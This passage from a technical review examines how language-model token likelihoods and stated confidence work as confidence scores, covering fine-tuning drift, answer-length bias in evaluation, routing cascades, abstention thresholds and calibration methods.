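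Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia. Before fine-tuning, the model begins its reply "The capital is" with probability 0.05, and then writes "Canberra" with probability 0.6 or "Sydney" with probability 0.3. Suppose fine-tuning on full-sentence answers raises the probability of that opening to 0.80 and also improves the choice of city.

| | Opening | Canberra | Sydney | Right sentence | Wrong sentence |
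|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.030 | 0.015 |
| After | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.600 | 0.160 |

The wrong sentence is now more than ten times as likely as before, even though the model has become better at choosing between the cities. Training raised the probability of a style, and wrong answers can be written in that style too. The correct sentence is still more likely than the wrong one, but anyone who keeps an old threshold, such as accepting every answer with a likelihood above 0.1, will now accept both.

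*Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) looked for such shifts in six models fine-tuned for translation, questions about a passage, or school mathematics. The average log-probability of their outputs tended to rise with each pass through the training data. In any one pass, it rose for 51% to 68% of the outputs, depending on the model and task, and many of those outputs did not improve in quality. Between the first and last passes, Llama 3.1 8B became more confident while its answer got worse on 51% of the passage questions, but Flan-T5 became less confident while its output improved on 80% of translations.

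The study attributes some of the drift to how closely outputs resemble the training examples. On two of the three tasks, confidence was slightly higher for outputs that resembled them more, whether or not those outputs were good. Fine-tuning made confidence scores worse at ranking outputs by quality in 112 of 216 combinations of task, model and score, and better in 104.

That even split is probably misleading. The changes for average log-probability and for average entropy are nearly equal in size and opposite in sign, such as +0.63 and −0.64 for one model on the passage questions. This suggests that the study did not reverse the sign of its entropy scores, in which case it counted some improvements as declines. For average log-probability alone, fine-tuning improved the ranking in 13 of 18 combinations of model and task, and four of the five declines were in mathematics.

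Bihani and Rayz (2024), in *Learning Shortcuts*, summarise earlier studies in which fine-tuning worsened miscalibration and confidence grew during training regardless of accuracy. They attribute this to overfitting in networks with very many parameters.

### When confidence on wrong answers falls

Fine-tuning can also lower a model's confidence in its wrong answers. In *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations*, Schwager, Münker and colleagues (2026) had two Ministral models predict whether a reader of a Luxembourgish news site would like or dislike a comment, given the reader's earlier votes. The models answered with a single token, 1 or 0. Schwager and colleagues fine-tuned them on 57,185 votes and tested them on 13,759 votes by other readers.

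| Model | Accuracy | Confidence, right answers | Confidence, wrong answers | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, before | 49.1% | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.165 |
| 3B, fine-tuned | 70.9% | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.009 |
| 8B, before | 53.6% | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.200 |
| 8B, fine-tuned | 75.8% | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.006 |

For the larger model, fine-tuning widened the gap in average confidence between right and wrong answers from 0.03 to 0.12. Its overall average confidence after fine-tuning was 0.753, almost exactly its accuracy. Wrong answers still had an average confidence of 0.66, but with only two options, confidence in the chosen one can't fall below 0.5, and votes are hard to predict.

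This setup is close to ideal for using likelihoods as confidence measures. The models were last trained on log loss, the test questions were of the same kind as the training examples, and the answer was a single token with no synonyms and no reasoning before it. Readers also disagreed in their votes, so training penalised the models for being too sure. Schwager and colleagues warn that the result covers one family of models and one dataset and may not carry over to free text.

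The other major exception concerns stated confidence. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with ordinary chat models built on the same base models, all with about 32 billion parameters. Each model reasoned about a question, then about its confidence, and then chose one of ten levels from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". The reasoning model did better on all three measures (ECE, Brier score and AUROC) in 33 of 36 combinations of model and question set.

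Higher accuracy does not explain the reasoning models' better confidence estimates. On one set of factual questions, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 was less accurate than its chat counterpart (57% against 64%) but had a lower ECE (0.209 against 0.246) and a higher AUROC (0.721 against 0.643). On trivia, the chat model Qwen2.5 gave more than 80% of its answers one of the top two confidence levels, while a reasoning version of it used a wider range of levels and had a lower ECE (0.042 against 0.129).

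Yoon and colleagues attribute reasoning models' better calibration to trying alternatives and going back over earlier steps. The reasoning models' calibration improved gradually as they reasoned, but the chat models' did not. Removing the alternatives and backtracking made calibration clearly worse, and chat models became better calibrated when examples in the prompt led them to reason this way. *Evaluating Large Language Model with Knowledge Oriented Language Specific Simple Question Answering* (2025) similarly found that all five of its reasoning models ranked among the top six of twelve models for calibration of stated confidence.

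These findings are compatible with those of *Multiple Choice Questions* because the two studies measured different things. Doubts during the reasoning have little effect on the probability of the final letter, but a model that states its confidence can take them into account. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) had already found that the stated confidence of GPT-4, an early chat model, was much better calibrated than its token probabilities, even after temperature scaling.

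The studies also used different models. *Multiple Choice Questions* tested ordinary chat models prompted for a few steps of reasoning, whereas Yoon and colleagues tested models trained to reason at length. Neither study compared letter probabilities with stated confidence on the same answers, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement comes from the confidence measure and how much from the models.

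## Audits of the tests: how answer length distorts the comparison of confidence scores

Multiple-choice answers are easy to mark, but free answers come in many wordings, and few researchers can pay people to read thousands of them. Most instead use a correctness function, an automatic rule or judge that compares each answer with a reference answer and marks it right or wrong. An AUROC for free answers therefore depends on the marking as well as on the confidence score. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) showed in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* that if the marking and the confidence score both depend on answer length, a test can favour the wrong score.

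### Marking errors that favour one score

ROUGE-L F1, a common correctness function, measures word overlap between an answer and a reference. It finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts, divides its length by the number of words in each text, and takes the harmonic mean of the two fractions. If the reference is "Paris", the answer "Paris" scores 1. "The capital of France is Paris" has one matching word out of six, so its fractions are 1/6 and 1, and it scores 0.29. Many studies count an answer as right only if it scores above 0.5, so they would mark this correct sentence wrong because of its length.

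Suppose a model gives 50 short and 50 long answers, and such a rule marks every correct short answer as correct but only a third of the correct long ones.

| | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 50 | 50 |
| Actually right | 30 | 30 |
| Marked right | 30 | 10 |

We compare two confidence scores on these answers. The useful score is high for 80% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones, whatever their length. The useless score depends only on length, and is high for short answers and low for long ones. The table gives the AUROC of each score with perfect marking, with the 20 marking errors spread evenly over short and long answers, and with all 20 errors on long answers.

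| Score | Perfect marking | Errors spread evenly | Errors on long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful score | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Length alone | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.71 |

The useful confidence score looks worse than it is when errors are spread evenly across answer lengths, but it still ranks above the useless one. When the errors fall on long answers, the useless score ranks higher.

Santilli and colleagues proved that this holds in general. Let a be the share of answers marked right that are right, and b the share of answers marked wrong that are wrong. If the marking errors are unrelated to the confidence score, their formula simplifies to

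measured AUROC − 0.5 = (a + b − 1) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

In the middle column, a is 1 and b is 40/60, so every score's distance from 0.5 shrinks to two thirds of its original size. Because this factor is the same for all scores, their order doesn't change as long as a + b is above 1, apart from chance variation, which a larger test reduces.

Marking errors that correlate with a confidence score bias its measured AUROC, and testing on more questions doesn't remove the bias. The AUROC is too high if the marking favours answers with high confidence scores, and too low if it favours those with low scores. Marking by word overlap favours short answers, so it inflates the AUROC of sequence probability, which falls with length, and lowers the AUROC of any score that rises with length.

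Santilli and colleagues suggest that unusual words could distort the comparison as length does, because they lower both an answer's likelihood and its chance of matching the reference answer.

### Seven ways to mark the same answers

To see how much this matters in practice, Santilli and colleagues computed eight confidence scores for four chat models of about 7 billion parameters each on four sets of questions. The scores included sequence probability, perplexity, semantic entropy and probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's internal states. The models had to answer in one brief but complete sentence. The researchers marked the answers with seven correctness functions. Some counted shared words, some compared numerical representations of meaning, and two had a language model judge the answers.

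The ranking of the confidence scores depended on how the answers were marked. Sequence probability, perplexity and the probes changed rank the most. Santilli and colleagues also tested answer length as a confidence score. Length was competitive with the actual scores when answers were marked by word overlap or by comparing meaning, but it came last when models judged the answers.

Four people judged each of 450 answers to check which marking functions could be trusted. The two model judges agreed best with people, followed by a version of ROUGE-L that counts only how much of the reference appears in the answer, so extra words don't lower the mark. The ranking of the confidence scores was fairly stable under these three. Most of the other functions agreed poorly with people, partly because the best cut-off between right and wrong varied with the task and with how wordy the answers were. At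 some cut-offs used in earlier studies, there was no agreement at all.

This casts some doubt on older results. Kuhn and colleagues, for example, used ROUGE-L in their tests of semantic entropy. Santilli and colleagues think the same problem may explain why sequence probability ranked so high in a 2023 benchmark.

Model judges are the best of the seven options, but the evidence for them comes from a narrower test than the main experiment. All 450 answers came from one model, Qwen2.5-7B, and one of the two judges was a larger model of the same family. The human raters decided only whether an answer meant the same as the reference, so an error in the reference would distort both the human and the model judgments. Judges also cost more to run, and their reliability depends on the model and the prompt.

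A judge can also introduce a shared bias. If the same model produces the confidence score and marks the answers, it may give high confidence to the same errors it marks as correct. When a model states its confidence, the same features of style may also influence both that confidence and the judge's marks. The version of ROUGE-L that ignores extra words avoids these problems, but a model can score well on it by listing several answers, one of which is right.

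### Averaging reverses the bias

Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) found in *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* that normalising confidence scores for length usually replaces one length bias with the opposite one. They ran base models of 8 to 9 billion parameters on translation, news summaries and school mathematics, with 2,000 examples from each dataset, and fitted a straight line to each score as a function of output length.

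The table shows the slopes for Llama 3.1 8B, scaled to be roughly comparable. The signs are set so that a positive slope means longer outputs have higher confidence or better quality.

| Task | Sequence probability | Perplexity | Mean token entropy | Measured quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German–English translation | −0.45 | +0.08 | +0.11 | −0.03 |
| News summaries | −0.14 | +0.26 | +0.28 | +0.06 |
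| School mathematics | −0.42 | +0.11 | +0.10 | −0.28 |

A good confidence score would rise and fall with answer quality, but none of the three does so consistently. In mathematics, longer solutions were more often wrong, presumably because harder problems take more steps. Sequence probability also fell with length, but more steeply than accuracy, while the two averaged scores rose. In summaries, quality rose slightly with length, but the averaged scores rose about four times as fast. In translation, averaging removed a length bias but left a much smaller one. Vashurin and colleagues also cite earlier work in which dividing by length overcorrected.

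Averaging overcorrects for length because later tokens tend to be easier to predict. Shi, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model*, measured the average log-probability of tokens by position and found that it rises over the course of an output and with distance from the last punctuation mark. Each word narrows what can follow, so a long text contains a larger share of easy tokens. If the first five tokens of every answer have a probability of 0.6 and all later ones 0.9, the geometric mean is 0.60 for a 5-token answer and 0.81 for a 20-token one, even if both are equally likely to be right.

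Braverman and colleagues measured the opposite drift, with base models becoming less predictable as they generate more text. But they studied long, freely sampled text, and most of the outputs here are only a sentence or a few steps long.

### Subtracting the effect of length

Vashurin and colleagues fit a line that predicts uncertainty from output length, then subtract the prediction from each output's score. Suppose the line predicts an uncertainty of 8 for a 20-token translation and 14 for a 40-token one. A 20-token translation with an uncertainty of 9 is 1 above its predicted value, and a 40-token translation with an uncertainty of 12 is 2 below its own. After the correction, the longer translation counts as more certain, although its raw uncertainty is higher. Fitting the line doesn't require anyone to grade the outputs.

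In mathematics, however, this would throw away useful information, because long solutions really are wrong more often. For mathematics and summaries, Vashurin and colleagues therefore fit another line that predicts quality from length, and add its effect back:

corrected uncertainty = uncertainty − uncertainty predicted from length − quality predicted from length

If quality falls with length, subtracting the predicted quality raises the uncertainty of long outputs. This step does need marked examples.

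The gains are improvements in how well each score picks out the outputs to reject, where 1 is a perfect result. In translation, graded by a quality model called COMET, sequence probability gained 0.09 on average, mean token entropy 0.08 and perplexity 0.05. One of the largest gains was on Llama's translations from Finnish, where the result for sequence probability rose from 0.19 to 0.47. In mathematics, perplexity gained 0.09 and mean token entropy 0.08, while sequence probability gained nothing, probably because its slope already had the right direction. Gains on summaries were 0.03 at most.

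After correction for answer length, mean token entropy was the best confidence score, or tied for best, in 22 of the 24 combinations of model and translation set when COMET was used to measure translation quality. Correcting with curves instead of straight lines did not consistently help.

The results also illustrate Santilli and colleagues' warning. When COMET was used to measure translation quality, Llama's uncorrected sequence probability beat its uncorrected perplexity on four of the eight translation sets, lost on three and tied on one. When MetricX, another quality model, was used on the same translations, perplexity won on all eight. COMET scores fell with length on every set, which would favour sequence probability, while MetricX scores did not fall consistently.

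The length correction is less neutral than it looks. Vashurin and colleagues treat translation quality as practically independent of length, but 15 of their 24 slopes for COMET against length are statistically significant, although most are small. When they add a quality trend back, any length bias in the quality measure becomes part of the corrected score. They then test the corrected score against the same measure, so it may do better partly because it shares that bias.

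### The case against normalisation

Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter (2024), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs*, argue that a score should not be normalised at all. They start from scoring rules, which penalise a prediction according to the outcome. A rule becomes a measure of uncertainty if we ask what penalty the model should expect on its own outputs. With log loss, the expected penalty is the entropy:

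−Σ p(y) log p(y), summed over all possible outputs y

Nobody can compute this sum exactly, so researchers estimate it from samples. Aichberger and colleagues replace log loss with the zero-one score, which gives a penalty of 0 if the output is the model's most probable one, y*, and 1 if it is anything else. The expected penalty is then the total probability of everything else:

Σ p(y), summed over all y except y* = 1 − p(y*)

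In the Vatican example, the most probable answer, y*, has a likelihood of 0.48, so the uncertainty is 0.52. The formula doesn't divide by length. Finding y* exactly is too slow, so the method uses the output of greedy search instead and scores it by its log-probability, also without dividing by length.

The derivation gives sequence probability a clear but limited meaning. The outcomes come from the model itself, so the result concerns the wording of the answer rather than its truth, and a paraphrase of y* counts as a miss. The zero-one score is accuracy expressed as a penalty, and unlike log loss, it can be minimized by probabilities other than the true ones. Finally, the quantity in the theory is the probability of the mode, the model's most likely output, which in some models is an empty text.

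A better search should bring the score closer to this quantity. Replacing greedy search with a beam of five slightly improved the AUROC on short answers marked by word overlap, but lowered the average AUROC on full-sentence answers from 0.62 to 0.57. The two searches produce different answers, so this isn't a clean comparison, but it gives little reason to search harder for the mode.

### Which marking produced the result

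Aichberger and colleagues tested six models on trivia, simple mathematics and questions people typed into Google. Greedy log-probability had the best AUROC in 13 of 18 settings and averaged 0.721. The best sampling method, a version of semantic entropy that uses ten samples and ignores their probabilities, averaged 0.707.

They used two correctness functions for short answers, a word-overlap score above 0.5 and a Llama 3.1 judge with 70 billion parameters. For full sentences, they used only the judge. The table averages the AUROC over the six models.

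| Answers and marking | Plain log-probability | Length-normalised | Semantic entropy, ten samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, word overlap | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Short, model judge | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Full sentences, model judge | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.61 |

The lead over semantic entropy is about 0.02 when answers are marked by word overlap and half that when the judge marks them, so part of it may come from the marking. The marking does not explain the harm from normalisation, which lowered the AUROC in all 18 settings and by far the most on full sentences, where a judge did all the marking.

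Aichberger and colleagues attribute this to dilution. One improbable token, like the doubtful year in a fluent sentence, barely changes the average but has its full effect on the sum. When a question asks for one fact, most of the other tokens in the answer are filler.

That explanation is plausible, but the study lacks a control to test it, since it does not report how well length alone would have done as a confidence score. If longer sentences were wrong more often, plain log-probability would have an advantage simply because it falls with length. Santilli and colleagues' results count against this, because length alone came last in their similar test with model judges. Still, only comparing answers of similar length could distinguish between the two explanations.

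### Comparing answers of similar length

*UMAS* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) made such a comparison in systems where several copies of a language model answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. The main tests combined two models, two ways of organising the exchange and five sets of questions, for a total of 20 settings with 200 questions each. A program marked the final answers by exact match, or by running the code in programming tasks, so wordiness should have had little effect on the marking.

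Length alone had an average AUROC of 0.66, higher than that of any existing confidence score in the study. Length is probably a real signal, since hard questions tend to produce long discussions. But this also means a score can do well here by measuring only length.

Li and colleagues sorted the answers in each setting into four groups by length, computed the AUROC within each group, and averaged the results, weighting each group by its size. They also measured how much each confidence score improves a prediction of correctness that already uses length. Their method averages the log-probabilities of all the messages in the exchange and gives more weight to a revision when the other copies were confident.

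| Score | AUROC, all answers | AUROC within length groups | AUROC added to length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length alone | 0.663 | 0.560 | – |
| Sequence probability | 0.621 | 0.584 | 0.018 |
| Perplexity | 0.560 | 0.579 | 0.019 |
| Predictive entropy (several samples) | 0.617 | 0.611 | 0.041 |
| UMAS | 0.745 | 0.693 | 0.056 |

Sequence probability beats perplexity by 0.06 across all answers, but by almost nothing among answers of similar length. Nearly all of its advantage in this test therefore came from length, so the overall lead supports Aichberger and colleagues less than it appears to. Perplexity scores better within the length groups than across all answers, because its bias towards long answers no longer lowers its score.

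The method of Li and colleagues still leads, but by a smaller margin. Rebuilding it on per-token averages lowered its overall AUROC from 0.745 to 0.700, so most of its performance does not depend on omitting length normalisation. On the four datasets without programming tasks, Li and colleagues also varied how the program extracted the final answer from a text, and their method came first under all seven definitions of a right answer.

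Four groups do not remove the effect of length completely, because lengths still vary within each group. This is presumably why length alone reaches 0.56 instead of 0.50. Narrower groups would remove more of the effect, but each would hold fewer answers, and 200 questions already leave only about 50 per group.

Neither normalising by length nor using the plain product is therefore right in every case. If longer answers are wrong more often, the product is a better guide to errors because it falls with length. Users may reasonably want that benefit, though they could also get it by counting tokens. If length doesn't predict errors, the product is biased against long answers, and the average is usually biased in favour of them.

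### Calibration error depends on the groups

The expected calibration error (ECE) can miss errors when answers are grouped only by confidence, just as it can when a bin is too wide, as in the example of squared confidences. Suppose a model gives every answer a confidence of 0.7. Half its answers are short and half are long, and it is right on 85% of the short ones and 55% of the long ones. If the answers are grouped only by confidence, they all fall into one group with an accuracy of 70%, so the ECE is 0. Grouping them by length as well shows that confidence is 15 points too low for short answers and 15 points too high for long ones, which gives an ECE of 0.15. A user who mostly asks for long answers would therefore get overconfident scores, even though the first ECE was 0.

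When groups are too small, even a perfectly calibrated score shows calibration error by chance. If its values all lie close to 0.7, the expected ECE is about 0.04 with 100 answers per group, 0.11 with 10, and 0.42 with one.

Small test sets are therefore a poor basis for comparing ECEs. For one model and one way of organising the exchange, Li and colleagues report an average ECE of 0.09 for their method and 0.17 for sequence probability, on sets of 200 questions. If each set were split into ten equal groups, a perfectly calibrated score near 0.7 would have an ECE of about 0.08 by chance. The ranking of the two methods also varied between sets, and on one set of mathematics questions sequence probability had the lower ECE, 0.03 against 0.06.

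### Controls for a fair comparison

A comparison of confidence scores on free answers is much easier to trust if the researchers:

- have people mark a sample of the answers, from the same models and tasks, and check whether the automatic marking makes more errors on long answers than on short ones;
- use a judge from a different model family than the model under test, and repeat the comparison with at least one other correctness function;
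- include answer length as a competing score;
- report AUROC within length groups, or the amount each score adds to length;
- test every likelihood score both with and without length normalisation, on the same answers;
- state the number and size of the groups behind each ECE, and give separate figures for short and long answers.

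## Likelihoods in working systems: routing, abstaining and selecting data

Confidence scores matter most when a program acts on them, for instance by passing a question to a larger model, withholding an answer or choosing a text for training. A bias in the score then wastes money or reduces accuracy. Researchers can measure these losses, but the cause is usually harder to identify.

### Routing questions to a larger model

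In a cascade, a small model answers every question first, and the questions it answers with low confidence go to a larger model. Gupta, Narasimhan and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Cascades*, compared scores for deciding which questions to pass on, using two FLAN-T5 models and 17 datasets. For each score, they passed on the questions with the least confident answers, varied the share passed on from none to all, and averaged the resulting quality. The table shows how far this average was above or below the average from passing on questions at random. The 80th percentile is the value that 80% of an answer's token probabilities fall below.

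| Task | Summed log-probability | Averaged log-probability | Least likely token | 80th percentile | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French–English translation | +2.8% | −1.0% | +2.8% | +2.2% | +3.0% |
| German–French translation | 0.0% | +0.5% | +0.3% | +2.8% | +3.6% |
| Trivia | −13.1% | +3.6% | −13.1% | +2.4% | +15.5% |
| Questions in Swahili | +9.7% | −5.2% | +7.1% | −9.7% | +5.2% |
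| Whether one sentence implies another | −2.6% | −0.3% | −2.0% | +7.3% | +10.4% |

In French–English translation, the summed log-probability passed mostly long outputs to the larger model. This was partly right, because the small model's longest translations often repeated themselves. An ideal rule, based on the true quality of both models' translations, would also have favoured passing on long ones, but less strongly. The averaged log-probability over-corrected for length. It passed on mostly short outputs and did slightly worse than chance. Across all 17 datasets, averaging to remove the length bias did worse than summing on nine and better on four.

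The least likely token picked out repetitions and unknown characters, while the 80th percentile picked out short, uncertain outputs. No percentile was best everywhere, so Gupta and colleagues trained a small network on the percentiles, the sum and the average to predict when the larger model would do better. This rule beat the plain sum on nine datasets and lost on six, mostly by small margins. It gained 15.5% on trivia, but both models were so weak there that the average quality rose only from about 0.084 to 0.097.

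In a newer test, the advantage of a learned rule mostly disappeared. In *Is Escalation Worth It?*, Bouchard (2026) used eight models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, on five sets of questions. Cascades of two models beat the best single model at the same cost by 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points, depending on the questions and the score. The gain was 2.80 to 7.73 points with length-normalised likelihood and 2.44 to 7.45 with a learned combination of five token-probability scores. Bouchard did not test the summed log-probability, so the results don't show whether its length bias still matters. Allowing more than two models added at most 0.43 points.

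Agreement between different models can also guide routing. In *Semantic Agreement Enables Efficient Open-Ended LLM Cascades*, Soiffer, Kolawole and Smith (2025) had three small models answer each question, and passed the question to a larger model when their answers differed in meaning. With 40% of the larger model's computation, this scored 0.843 on questions about a passage, against 0.823 for the best cascade that used token probabilities. On trivia, token probabilities did better, at 0.776 against 0.750. Part of the lead on passages may come from choosing the best of the three answers, which the method also allows, rather than from routing.

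### Question difficulty and routing gains

A score can detect the small model's errors well and still be a poor guide to routing, because passing on a question helps only if the larger model gets it right. Bouchard derives a formula for this. For a cascade of two models, the gain in accuracy over random routing, averaged over all shares of questions passed on, is

a₁(1 − a₁)(AUROC₁ − 0.5) − a₂(1 − a₂)(AUROC₂ − 0.5)

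Here a₁ and a₂ are the accuracies of the small and large models. AUROC₁ measures how well the small model's confidence predicts its own correctness, and AUROC₂ measures how well that confidence predicts the large model's correctness. Suppose a₁ is 60%, a₂ is 80% and AUROC₁ is 0.80. If the small model's confidence is unrelated to the large model's errors, the gain is 0.24 × 0.30, or 7.2 percentage points. If it mostly reflects how hard a question is for any model, AUROC₂ might be 0.75, and the gain falls to 3.2 points.

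Problem difficulty can also make a score look more informative than it is. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) tested Gemma 3 models with 1 and 12 billion parameters on 250 school mathematics problems. The small model's averaged log-probability predicted its errors with an AUROC of 0.647. The number of calculation lines in the reference solution predicted them equally well (0.649), although a working system would not have that solution. A simplified form of semantic entropy, which ignores token probabilities, reached 0.871 with ten samples.

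On artificial arithmetic problems, the averaged log-probability ranked answers worse than chance. Semantic entropy reached AUROCs of 0.830 and 0.867 in two runs, but a score computed from the number of digits and operations in the question, without calling a model, reached 0.839 and 0.830. Semantic entropy therefore added nothing useful on arithmetic, though it clearly helped on the school problems, and its AUROC alone would not have shown the difference. Lin and colleagues found a similar problem with agents, whose stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the current step number.

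Assuming compute is proportional to model size, the best cascade with ten samples also used 39% more compute than sending every question straight to the larger model. With five samples, some cascades used 3% to 18% less compute than the larger model and were at least as accurate.

A routing gain therefore shows that a score is useful for one pair of models and one kind of question, but it rarely shows why. The score may have reflected errors in particular answers, the difficulty of the questions or the length of the outputs, and researchers need controls such as the digit count to tell which.

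### A threshold of 0.9 on new questions

A system that abstains withholds answers below a confidence threshold and usually sends those questions to a person. Suppose a company grades 1,000 answers and sets the threshold at 0.9. It then uses the same threshold on 1,000 new questions, where the model is just as accurate and ranks its answers just as well, but its confidence is inflated.

| Answers | Share right | Confidence, old questions | Confidence, new questions |
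|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 95% | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 200 | 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 200 | 30% | 0.30 | 0.70 |

On the old questions, the system accepts 600 answers, of which 30 are wrong. On the new ones, it accepts 800, of which 110 are wrong. If an error costs $20 and a human check costs $2, the total cost rises from $1,400 to $2,600. Raising the threshold to 0.95 brings the cost back to $1,400. The AUROC is the same on both sets, so good ranking is enough if someone can set the threshold using marked answers to the same kind of question.

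Calibration becomes necessary when the program has to compare expected costs. Accepting an answer is cheaper than checking it if

(1 − confidence) × cost of an error < cost of a check

At these prices, the break-even confidence is 0.9. It drops to 0.5 if an error costs $4 and rises to 0.99 if an error costs $200, so a system that handles questions with different stakes needs confidences that are correct over the whole range. For the middle group in the table, the inflated confidence of 0.92 implies an expected loss of $1.60 per answer when an error costs $20, but the actual expected loss is $8.

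Reinforcement learning and preference training can cause this kind of inflation, and *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) found it again on seven tasks. A company that switches model versions should therefore expect to reset its threshold.

In *UCCI*, Kotte (2026) gives calibration more credit than his results support. He studied a photo-management system in which a 4-billion-parameter model extracts details such as the camera and lens from search queries, and passes uncertain cases to a 12-billion-parameter model. The uncertainty score uses the average gap between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens. Kotte converted this score into an error probability by fitting an increasing curve to marked answers, which cut the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.12 to 0.03. He reports that the cascade cost 31% less than the larger model alone and was only slightly less accurate.

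An increasing curve doesn't reorder the queries, so the calibration can help someone choose a threshold, but it can't improve on the routing that a well-chosen threshold would give. The 31% saving is also too high, because Kotte's cost formula includes only one model per query, although the small model has to run first to produce the score. His figures imply that the cascade passed about 53% of queries to the larger model, and including the cost of both models for those queries reduces the saving to about 13%.

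### Choosing training examples by likelihood

Developers often train a model on reasoning written by stronger models. Some select the texts to which the model being trained already assigns the highest average log-probability, on the theory that these suit it best. Wang, Miao and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* that this method favours texts with long reasoning steps.

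In one experiment, four models wrote a total of 20 solutions to each of 800 mathematics problems, and Qwen3-4B-Base was used to score all 16,000. The selected solutions had more tokens per step than the rejected ones, while total length mattered much less. The first token of a step is hard to predict because the reasoning can go in several directions, and a longer step has more easily predicted tokens to raise the average. In one 8-token step, the opening word "But" had a log-probability of −6.69, and the step averaged −2.15. In a 67-token step, "But" had a log-probability of −5.48, and the step averaged −0.41.

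Wang and colleagues tried two corrections. One leaves out the first token of every step. The other uses regression to estimate how much the share of first tokens lowers a solution's average, then removes that effect. The table shows accuracy on a set of mathematics problems after training on the selected solutions. As a check, the last column shows accuracy after training on the solutions with the lowest scores after the regression correction.

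| Model in training | No correction | First tokens left out | Regression, highest scores | Regression, lowest scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 59.4% | 77.8% | 80.0% | 77.4% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 72.0% | 81.4% | 85.4% | 79.6% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 79.4% | 89.9% | 93.2% | 86.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 61.5% | 80.6% | 81.6% | 79.6% |

Even the solutions with the lowest corrected scores were much better training data than those with the highest uncorrected scores, so most of the improvement came from removing the bias. Choosing solutions with the highest corrected scores instead of the lowest added only 2 to 6 points, so likelihood was a fairly weak guide to good training data.

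The uncorrected methods tended to choose solutions from a single source model, while the corrected ones drew more evenly on all four. Some of the gain may therefore come from this variety rather than from shorter steps.

### Confidence as a reward

*Guided by Gut* (Ghasemabadi, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward that combines confidence with correctness. Rewarding confidence alone could easily make errors more confident, because a wrong answer at 0.99 would score higher than a right one at 0.60. The paper's reward is 1 + C⁴ for a right answer and 1 − 10C⁴ for a wrong one, where C is a confidence computed from token probabilities in the last steps of the reasoning. At C = 0.9, the reward is 1.66 for a right answer and −5.56 for a wrong one. At C = 0.5, the rewards are 1.06 and 0.38.

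Before this training, the model was often highly confident in wrong answers. Rewarding correctness alone left its confidence largely unchanged, while the combined reward made confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Ma, Wen and colleagues, by contrast, found that confidence rose steadily under a correctness reward. Ghasemabadi and colleagues trained on only 817 examples, which may have been too few to produce the same rise.

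They then used the confidence to guide a search over reasoning steps and to weight the votes for each final answer. With 64 reasoning paths, a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 46.7% of the problems in a 2025 mathematics competition using this method, and 36.7% using simple majority voting. On the 2024 competition, it solved 66.7% with either method. Each competition has 30 problems, so the 10-point difference in 2025 amounts to three problems.

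The exact shape of a reward also affects calibration. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) analyses a family of rewards that are highest, on average, when a model's confidence equals its chance of being right. These rewards still favour overconfidence in a model that has not fully learned to judge its chances, because being too confident lowers the expected reward less than being too unsure. For one member of this family (k = 10) and an answer with a 50% chance of being right, a confidence of 0.7 lowers the expected reward by 0.017, while a confidence of 0.3 lowers it by 0.026.

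Rewards for calibration also work less well when a model rarely states low confidence before training. Training can reinforce only the confidence values the model outputs, so it rarely reinforces low ones. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), such a reward lowered the ECE but did not improve the AUROC.

### Repairs that use marked answers

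Temperature scaling needs the least data because it fits a single number, but the wrong number can worsen calibration, as happened when Jiang and colleagues reused a temperature on new question sets. When Liu and colleagues tested temperature scaling with Llama 2 7B on eight tasks, the average ECE rose from 0.137 to 0.145, and the largest increase, from 0.169 to 0.246, was on biographies. The scaling did not change which answers were in the more confident half.

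LitCab adds one small layer to the language model, increasing its parameter count by less than 2%. For each token, the layer adjusts the scores of all the words in the vocabulary. Training pushes the length-normalised likelihood of right answers above that of wrong ones, so the method can change the ranking of answers as well as the scale of their likelihoods.

LitCab lowered the average ECE to 0.093, but more than half of that improvement came from one task, a set of questions with several answers each, where the ECE fell from 0.290 to 0.096. LitCab hardly improved the ranking of answers by confidence, as average accuracy among the more confident half rose only from 45.9% to 46.1%. Liu and colleagues trained a separate layer for each task, so the results don't show how LitCab would do on unfamiliar questions.

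A trained calibrator can rank answers worse than the raw probability does. *Influences on LLM Calibration* (2025) reports that, on trivia questions with no examples in the prompt, one calibrator improved the ECE from 0.238 to 0.189 but worsened the AUROC from 0.735 to 0.689. With examples in the prompt, the same type of calibrator improved both measures considerably.

The best evidence on unfamiliar questions comes from Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*. They found that perplexity generally predicted correctness poorly when models answered exam questions in their own words, and predicted it no better in more capable models. They then trained models on graded answers to predict whether a proposed answer was right. Training on about 1,000 graded answers was enough to beat the simpler methods and worked nearly as well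 as training on 20,000.

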